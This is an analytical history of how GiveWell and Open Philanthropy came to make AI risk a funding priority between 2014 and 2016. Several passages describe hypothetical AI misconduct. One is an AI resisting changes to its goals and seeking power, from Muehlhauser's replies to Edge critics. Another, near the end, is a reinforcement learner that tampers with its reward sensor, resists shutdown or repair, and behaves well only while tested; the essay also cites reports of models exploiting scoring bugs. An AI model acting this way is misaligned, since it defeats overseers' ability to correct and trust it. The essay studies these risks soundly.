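AI was third on the shortlist of catastrophic risks that Berger published in June 2014. He reported that most academic AI researchers did not seem to regard the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, and he would normally have deferred to them. But he had never seen credible AI researchers defend this view in a rigorous public assessment. He thought funding one could be valuable, even if it concluded that the majority were right not to worry. If GiveWell pursued AI, he expected it to spend less there than on biosecurity or geoengineering.

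Many researchers did want work on nearer-term problems, such as accidents in crucial systems. This raised Berger's interest only slightly, because he did not think those problems could become global catastrophes.

Karnofsky added a note to the post saying he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He agreed that expert opinion was a reason to think there was little useful work to do yet. But he thought the stakes were large enough to justify trying even if the chance of making a difference was relatively low. He wanted people to work full-time on what preparations were possible, with substantial help from mainstream computer scientists. He guessed that researchers were inactive without a good reason.

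In 2012 he had rejected arguments that relied on tiny probabilities. His note fits that position only if "relatively low" meant something like one in a hundred, but he gave no figure. Berger's public assessment would have been useful whichever of them was right.

### "Superintelligence" and Puerto Rico

Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence* that summer. He argued that AI might advance quickly from human-level to far greater ability, and that this might produce a very powerful agent with the wrong objectives. In one simplified example, an AI running a factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts the whole Earth into paperclips. As with Yudkowsky's smiley faces, the mistake would be in the goal, not the AI's understanding. Staff drew the same distinction a year later in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced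 Artificial Intelligence*.

Karnofsky skimmed the book before its release. He thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, he said that its reception changed his mind more than anything else. Public figures praised the book. Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", that of making a powerful AI system's objectives match what people want. Karnofsky's friends in machine learning gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He also saw no AI researcher use the tool argument, which he had once assumed was the profession's unspoken objection.

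The most useful evidence is what his friends told him. If the arguments were new to people in the field, those people could not have been withholding a refutation. This is second-hand evidence from one man's social circle, but it fits what Russell had told GiveWell. Since moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky had also gathered that some researchers avoided the subject for fear of seeming unserious. Praise from public figures is much weaker evidence, because the question was what specialists knew.

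The staff paused their investigation when they learned that the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation led by the physicist Max Tegmark, was planning a conference on AI. It took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Howie Lempel, a staff member, attended with Steinhardt. No journalists attended, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) says nobody could share a participant's statements without permission, so outsiders cannot check what the two men heard. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, had expected objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were dangerous, but he recalled in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) that people quickly agreed there were many challenges ahead.

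The researchers at the conference were not a random sample of the field. The Future of Life Institute ran it with CSER, and according to CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, Jaan Tallinn paid for it. Tallinn had co-founded both organisations and was the MIRI donor who had argued with Karnofsky in 2011. Sceptics with good counterarguments may not have attended.

An open letter followed within a week. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, including Russell, Dietterich and all three founders of DeepMind, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Thousands more people signed later, and Mitchell is also on the list. The letter's text, in Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), praises the potential benefits of AI and recommends research to make systems "robust and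 beneficial", without mentioning superintelligence or extinction. The attached document does discuss losing control of advanced AI, among many other subjects.

In March, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) still called the conference a "major update." The staff thought the letter made it fairly clear that a wide variety of experts saw real risks and believed useful research could begin. They now considered AI highly important, though biosecurity remained their first priority. They could not yet judge how crowded the field was, because Elon Musk had just given it $10 million.

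Karnofsky recalled in 2016 that he had never taken the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But the letter and reports from the conference convinced him that he had been wrong to expect strong hidden counterarguments. He concluded that no academic field had real expertise in the subject, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI. This lack of expertise explains the silence, but it also left him relying on people already convinced of the danger.

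His account is one decision-maker's recollection, written after he had decided to make AI a priority. His June 2014 note is better evidence of what he thought at the time, and it shows that he already suspected researchers had no good reason for their inaction. The book and the conference confirmed a view he was leaning towards, so he may have read ambiguous evidence too favourably.

He also gave reasons unrelated to the researchers' silence. He had learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. These methods made agents look easier to build than tools, and they made it harder to see how a system reached its decisions. MIRI had become better organised, and his opinion of the effective altruism movement had improved. He did not think he had been careless before, but he acknowledged that his new views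 might be as flawed as his old ones.

### Counting the letter both ways

In its August 2015 report, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it did not know what the signatories had meant. If they thought losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth studying, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had signed without engaging with that question, that was also concerning, because people well placed to examine the danger were apparently failing to do so.

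This looks like a test that would increase worry whatever the result. A person's belief before a test should equal the average of what they would believe after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If every result would make them more worried, they should have been more worried already, and they learn nothing new from the test. The test looks worse because in 2012 Karnofsky had counted the profession's silence as evidence against MIRI.

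Researchers could instead have refused to sign, added a disclaimer, or published a good argument that preparation was pointless. Such an argument would have counted against the cause. The staff said they had made "fairly extensive attempts" to find sophisticated arguments of this kind, including by approaching senior computer scientists.

The two readings of the letter also support different conclusions. If the experts who signed it believe AI is dangerous, that is evidence about the danger itself. If they have not looked into the question, their signatures show only that someone should and that few people are doing so. Open Philanthropy took the experts' lack of engagement as a reason both to be concerned and to invest in preparation, but it is a reason only to invest.

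A more serious weakness is that the report left out people who had considered the danger, thought it remote, and signed because they wanted AI to be reliable. Their signatures are weak evidence in either direction. GiveWell had interviewed two people who seem to fit this description, Mitchell and Dietterich. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also signed. In December 2014 he had argued that fears of AI wrongly equate intelligence with autonomy, in an essay that the blog The Dragon's Tales reposted as *TIme to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014). Brooks (2017) praised him for arguing against the idea that AI is an existential threat.

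### The critics who spoke up

Whether the test could have failed in practice depends on how the staff treated critics who published their reasons. The staff considered "The Myth of AI", a November 2014 discussion on the website Edge, broadly representative of the arguments against worrying about AI, and found those arguments largely unconvincing.

The discussion began with *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier 2014), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that talk of superintelligence was a new religion that distracted people from real problems, such as companies using translators' work to train software without paying them. He imagined a swarm of cheap killer drones and thought it would not matter whether terrorists or an AI had sent them. The drones did the killing, so he thought society should control the drones. Controlling a weapon works if it is already known but, as Muehlhauser pointed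 out, works less well against a system clever enough to find new ways of doing harm. Muehlhauser compared Lanier's argument to saying that humans rule the planet because of their hands and not their intelligence.

Muehlhauser answered three other contributors in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014). The physicist Lee Smolin thought the worry rested on Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. Muehlhauser replied that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than leading AI scientists, whose median estimate gave it an even chance by 2050. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why an intelligent machine would want to conquer anyone. Muehlhauser agreed that intelligence does not bring a lust for power, but said that almost any goal would give a machine reason to seek power. An AI whose only goal was to calculate more digits of pi would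 still have reason to get all the computers it could. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, saw no advantage to an AI in making itself unalterable. Muehlhauser answered that an AI is more likely to achieve its present goals if nobody can change them.

Russell made a related argument that a system whose goal depends on only a few of the things it controls will often push the others to extremes, because the goal sets no limits on them. If a company told such a system to deliver parcels as fast as possible and forgot to mention road safety, the deliveries would be fast and dangerous. Harm of this kind doesn't require evil intent or consciousness, which many of the critics had set out to disprove.

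The staff were right that much of the Edge discussion missed the main argument, but the discussion was a poor place to look for the best case against that argument. The editor had asked for comments of up to 500 words in response to Lanier's essay rather than Bostrom's book. Hardly any of the 18 contributors, apart from Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were known for AI research.

Brooks had made a fuller case that same week in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. Deep learning could recognise a cat in a picture but did not give a machine any goals of its own. His former company's Roomba vacuum cleaner could find its way around a house and return to dirty patches, but it did not know that people or houses existed. He expected it to take centuries to connect such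 abilities to a real understanding of the world. Even MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) credited him with dispelling common myths about the state of the art.

This was the kind of reasoned public rebuttal by a leading researcher that the staff said they had been looking for. Its weakness was that Brooks wrote mostly about machines that intend harm, while Bostrom feared machines that pursue a badly chosen goal. Brooks also cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts had done no better than anyone else. That finding weakens his own forecast of centuries as much as it weakens forecasts of twenty years.

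Brooks's essay described the limits of existing systems, so despite its title it did not make Karnofsky's old tool argument, which was about a far more powerful AI. Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy was closer to that argument, so Karnofsky was not quite right in recalling that no AI researcher had argued along those lines. The staff had not dropped the idea either, since their 2015 report still listed it among the uncertainties.

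The report also gave a better reason for waiting than anything on Edge. The staff thought that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and that people working closer to that time would understand the systems better and might do the important work regardless of what anyone did in 2015. Against this, the staff noted that a safety field might take years to build, and that many researchers in a recent survey had given human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. Mitchell and Brooks expected it to take much longer, but the case for starting early required only a modest chance that they were wrong.

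## From a first grant to a priority, 2015–2016

Berger was less certain about AI than about the other two contenders on his June 2014 list of catastrophic risks. He was not confident that it belonged above some of the risks he had left off, though Karnofsky already hoped to make it a priority. Two years later, Karnofsky decided to spend more senior staff time on AI than on any other cause.

### AI's place in the ranking

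GiveWell had planned for 2014 to commit several years and $5–30 million a year to a few causes. By March 2015, it had replaced that plan with a longer list of priorities. The staff wanted to be close to making one "big bet" within six months, either a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million, in whichever cause offered a good opportunity. Biosecurity alone ranked at the top, and AI was in the second tier with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and work that might help against several risks at once.

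The staff also published a spreadsheet of their ratings. AI was in the second tier even though they rated its danger "high", the same as biosecurity and above geoengineering. They called the opportunities to reduce that danger "highly uncertain" and saw little need for a full-time specialist. Few people worked in the field, and Elon Musk's $10 million might already cover the best projects. They planned only to follow the field for the time being.

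The staff revised the spreadsheet in August 2015 or later. Since the previous version, they had seen hundreds of researchers compete for funding from Elon Musk. They now ranked AI second to biosecurity and considered geoengineering unlikely to become a priority soon. Their rating of the danger from AI had not changed, but they now thought there were credible ways to spend money on AI, though these were hard to evaluate. They planned to hire someone on a trial basis.

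### The Future of Life Institute grant

Musk gave the $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which invited researchers to apply for the first $6 million. According to Open Philanthropy, about 300 applicants requested a total of nearly $100 million. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) described this as the first funding competition to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety. The staff wanted it to go well because rejection might discourage good researchers from working on the subject.

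Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Amodei, who was now one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The staff concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones, and in May they told the institute to expect at least $1 million more. A panel of experts met in late June to choose the winners. Open Philanthropy's staff attended and concentrated on the proposals whose funding depended on their contribution. Open Philanthropy settled on a grant of $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel thought strongest.

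The grant made up for two limits on Musk's contribution. He had capped it at $6 million, and the institute had to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Applicants generally wanted the same amount each year for one, two or three years, so funding the shorter projects would leave some of the later years' money unspent. Open Philanthropy's money could go to those projects, and its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period. GiveWell thought the extra projects were very unlikely to have won money from the competition without the grant, though some might have found it elsewhere.

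Three of the 37 winning projects would develop ways for AI to learn what people want by observing them. Others would study how AI systems could explain their decisions, how people could keep control of autonomous weapons, and how to keep the economic effects of AI beneficial. Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, received money to work on the goals of superintelligent systems. Dietterich, who had told GiveWell in 2014 that he saw no evidence for a chain reaction of self-improvement, received money for a project on helping AI systems recognise unfamiliar situations.

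The staff were pleased with the results but found some faults in the process. The institute was asking them for money while advising them how to spend it, and it had overestimated the number of very strong first-round proposals. It had also told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions then dropped out, perhaps for this reason. The winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI.

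Many of the people involved also knew each other. Muehlhauser had left MIRI to become a GiveWell analyst, and MIRI submitted two proposals. Daniel Dewey helped run the competition and was a friend and former colleague of Beckstead, who took part in the grant decision. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. The expert panel made favouritism less likely, but staff with these ties still decided how much extra money the panel could award.

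Open Philanthropy saw the number of applications as a sign that useful work was possible. The number is better evidence that researchers will take up a subject if someone pays them to, as Dietterich had predicted. Their work might not make AI safer, which the staff called the grant's largest risk.

### The August 2015 report and Dewey's survey

Open Philanthropy published its report on AI in the same month as the grant. The staff classed the report as a shallow investigation, although they had been discussing the subject for years. They concentrated on the dangers that people might lose control of an advanced AI system or use one to harm others.

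The argument about losing control began with the observation that humans often decide the fate of other animals because they are more intelligent. That intelligence evolved in a fairly short time, so the gap may be small on an absolute scale. A machine with a similar advantage over humans might displace them simply by competing for resources. Trial and error might not prevent this. Engineers can show that a bridge is safe because they understand its properties and it has only one job, but nobody knew how to do the same for a system that learns quickly and acts in many different settings. The staff also thought researchers had made much more progress in teaching machines facts than in giving them suitable goals.

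The comparison with animals makes the danger plausible but does not show how likely it is, since no animal had any part in designing humans. Open Philanthropy acknowledged several ways the argument might fail. A narrower AI that only read scientific papers and proposed experiments might transform the world first. A system with a bad goal might tamper with its own reward and do nothing worse. Progress might also be slow enough for people to adapt; chess programs, for example, took decades to go from matching strong human players to beating everyone.

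Amodei suggested the most worrying form of misuse, in which a government might use AI to manage its military strategy and a rival that expected this might lose confidence in its nuclear deterrent. He thought this danger might be among the most serious, the least studied and the hardest to address. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had mostly worked on loss of control.

The staff found more to fund on the technical side. Amodei and Steinhardt recommended research on AI systems that learn people's values, recognise when they are likely to be wrong, make decisions people can understand, and keep working when conditions change. Very few organisations did this work. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute still had only about $1 million a year each, and the others, including the Future of Life Institute and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, were new.

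After making the grant, Open Philanthropy contracted Dewey to survey the whole field. This was probably the trial hire in the spreadsheet, since he later became the programme officer for AI. Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute. His post *three areas of research on the superintelligence control*, which announced an introduction to the subject he had written for students, had divided the research into predicting what superintelligent machines would be like, working out how society should respond, and designing systems that people could control.

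### A 10% chance within twenty years

Karnofsky also changed his mind during 2015 about how soon powerful AI might arrive. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave three ways in which a system might qualify:

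- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that important.
- It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at a similar cost.
- It could itself be the decisive technology, for example in surveillance or weapons.

Such a system would not have to think like a person or be good at everything.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a very thorough investigation would support this figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

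Surveys of researchers supported the same conclusion. Muehlhauser (2015) had reviewed them for Open Philanthropy in *What do we know about AI timelines?* In the survey Karnofsky found most useful, researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the average was 2034. But Karnofsky gave these answers little weight, because he thought most researchers had given them without much thought.

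He relied more on Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, three friends who were early in their research careers. With three other researchers, they had listed the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce and discussed how someone might achieve each one. Much depended on whether a few general methods would be enough or every skill would need its own invention. Deep learning was some evidence that general methods would be enough. It had helped researchers cut the error rate in an image-recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human, and it also worked for speech, Atari games and Go. The group's list of unsolved problems was not clearly long, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Their combined estimates suggested a chance of 10% or more.

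This was weak support for a major decision. Six researchers willing to spend months on the question are not a representative sample, and they had not published their list for others to check. Karnofsky accepted that he could not expect to convince readers. He argued that his figure was still more than a guess, because a longer list of problems or lower estimates from his advisers would have reduced it. For comparison, he gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

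He also wrote that he could find no solid justification for a figure below 10%. This comes close to an argument he rejected in the same post, that a probability must be fairly high if nobody can show it is low. However, later events have supported his advisers' view on general methods, as AI systems built with deep learning now write essays, program computers and do mathematics.

### The decision of May 2016

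In a second Open Philanthropy post that May, Karnofsky argued for acting, using the same three criteria as in the earlier survey of risks.

He expected AI to do more good than harm, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because people would take precautions. He still considered the cause an outlier in importance, since he could think of nothing else as likely to transform the world so soon with such a wide gap between the best and worst outcomes. He thought this more than made up for a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years", even compared with US policy reforms that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

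He did not show the calculation, but it might work like this. Suppose transformative AI would have a 1% chance of killing everyone if it arrived, a figure invented for illustration. With a 10% chance of arrival within 20 years, the risk over that period would be 0.1%, or an expected loss of seven million lives in a population of seven billion. Research that removed a thousandth of that risk would save the equivalent of 7,000 lives. The uncertain timing is therefore easy to outweigh if grants can reduce the danger at all.

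The cause also looked less crowded than it had in March 2015. Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder as large. Most of the few organisations working on the risks had links to effective altruism, and few of their staff were experienced machine learning researchers. Some companies had expressed interest, but only informally.

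Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He had believed that AI would change so much before it became transformative that technical work done at the time would almost certainly be irrelevant. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. If transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, it was more likely to resemble existing systems. He had also learned of specific problems that seemed worth studying however long transformative AI took to arrive.

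One of these concerned reinforcement learning. A program that learns to play Atari games tries to maximise its score. A more capable system acting in the real world might discover that it could alter the sensor that reports its score, then try to stop anyone from switching it off or repairing the sensor. It might behave well throughout testing because it had not yet learned to alter the sensor. Researchers would need to give it a goal in the world itself, which it could observe only indirectly. METR found in 2025 that leading models exploited bugs in scoring code, which suggests that a milder form of this problem carried over to later systems.

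In June, Karnofsky (2016) recommended a new paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in a piece with the same title. The paper, by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described five technical problems related to accidents. It was good evidence that researchers could state such problems precisely, but weaker evidence of independent support, since four of its authors were friends and advisers of Open Philanthropy.

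Karnofsky was mainly risking staff time. He knew of few projects that were ready for funding, and Open Philanthropy was shorter on senior staff than on money, so he would normally have preferred a cause that needed less work. But he thought a year of attention would put the staff in a much better position to find good grants, and he promised to review the decision after about a year.

Before announcing the priority, the staff asked 35 AI researchers they did not already know well for their opinions, making a particular effort to reach sceptics. They held 25 conversations, about three-quarters with senior researchers in universities and companies. Most of those who had views were broadly supportive, and the staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But a few well-known researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who talked had not thought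 much about the subject. The conversations gave the staff some reason to expect cooperation, but little new evidence about the danger.

### Reservations and criticism

Karnofsky worried that he was in an "echo chamber", where his advisers and the effective altruism movement reinforced one another's opinions. He did not consider this a fatal problem, and searching for sceptics partly addressed it. But the search could do little to make the timeline estimate more independent, since it still came largely from his friends.

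He also feared publicity would lead to exaggerated press coverage, and then to regulation that slowed useful research or drove it abroad. The staff replied that governments might regulate AI anyway, and that careful policy research would make bad rules less likely. They were willing to fund analysts who might argue against regulation for the foreseeable future. They also thought people would see less need for regulation if computer scientists were visibly working on safety.

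Karnofsky acknowledged that the work might be futile because so little was known about the technology, but he argued that grants would at least increase the number of capable people thinking about the problem, who could be useful later even if their first projects failed. He also considered it possible that companies and other funders would do everything necessary without him, but thought that existing work fell well short of what the field could use.

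Preventing accidents might also turn out to be easy. Dewey (2017) answered in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that building a research field and then finding the problems easier than expected would be a fairly good outcome. It would be good for the world, but Open Philanthropy would still have given up whatever the same staff and money could have achieved in biosecurity or global health.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky thought Ng might be right that some kinds of AI were centuries away. But he had found no systematic argument for this, and many other researchers expected powerful AI much sooner.

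More recently, Open Philanthropy has drawn scrutiny for concentrating on extreme dangers, such as AI that helps terrorists or goes rogue, according to *Cari Tuna*, a profile of its president. Karnofsky had given his reasons for this focus in 2016. He expected problems such as job losses to develop gradually, leaving time to respond, and to do less damage at worst. They also already received more attention. This is a sensible way for one funder to choose, but less so if that funder grows large enough to decide what a whole field studies.

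### The first grants and what followed

By September 2016, the press report *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* described AI as near the top of Open Philanthropy's priorities. The first grants that year included one to MIRI and a much larger one to Russell and his colleagues at the new Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Grants to Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal and to OpenAI followed in 2017. Dewey described the OpenAI grant as an active partnership, not simply a donation.

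The aim was to build a field. Nobody could run repeated experiments on the long-term future, so Dewey planned to measure progress by whether more and better researchers were joining. Professors and PhD students in machine learning already had most of the necessary skills. He was much less sure where to find people who could advise governments and companies on strategy, and admitted that Open Philanthropy did not really know how to build a field for that work. A year after Karnofsky's decision, Dewey thought the case had become stronger, because few other funders had arrived and researchers had been easier to interest than expected.

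Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* still describes AI as a long-standing area of the organization's work. Amodei and Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025, so three of the people behind the 2016 estimate have since worked on building the technology it concerned. OpenAI has become one of Anthropic's main commercial rivals. The 20 years in the estimate end in 2036, and Karnofsky's figure of at least 10% now looks cautious. As of December 2026, AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but it can already do substantial parts of scientific research, which was the first route in his definition.
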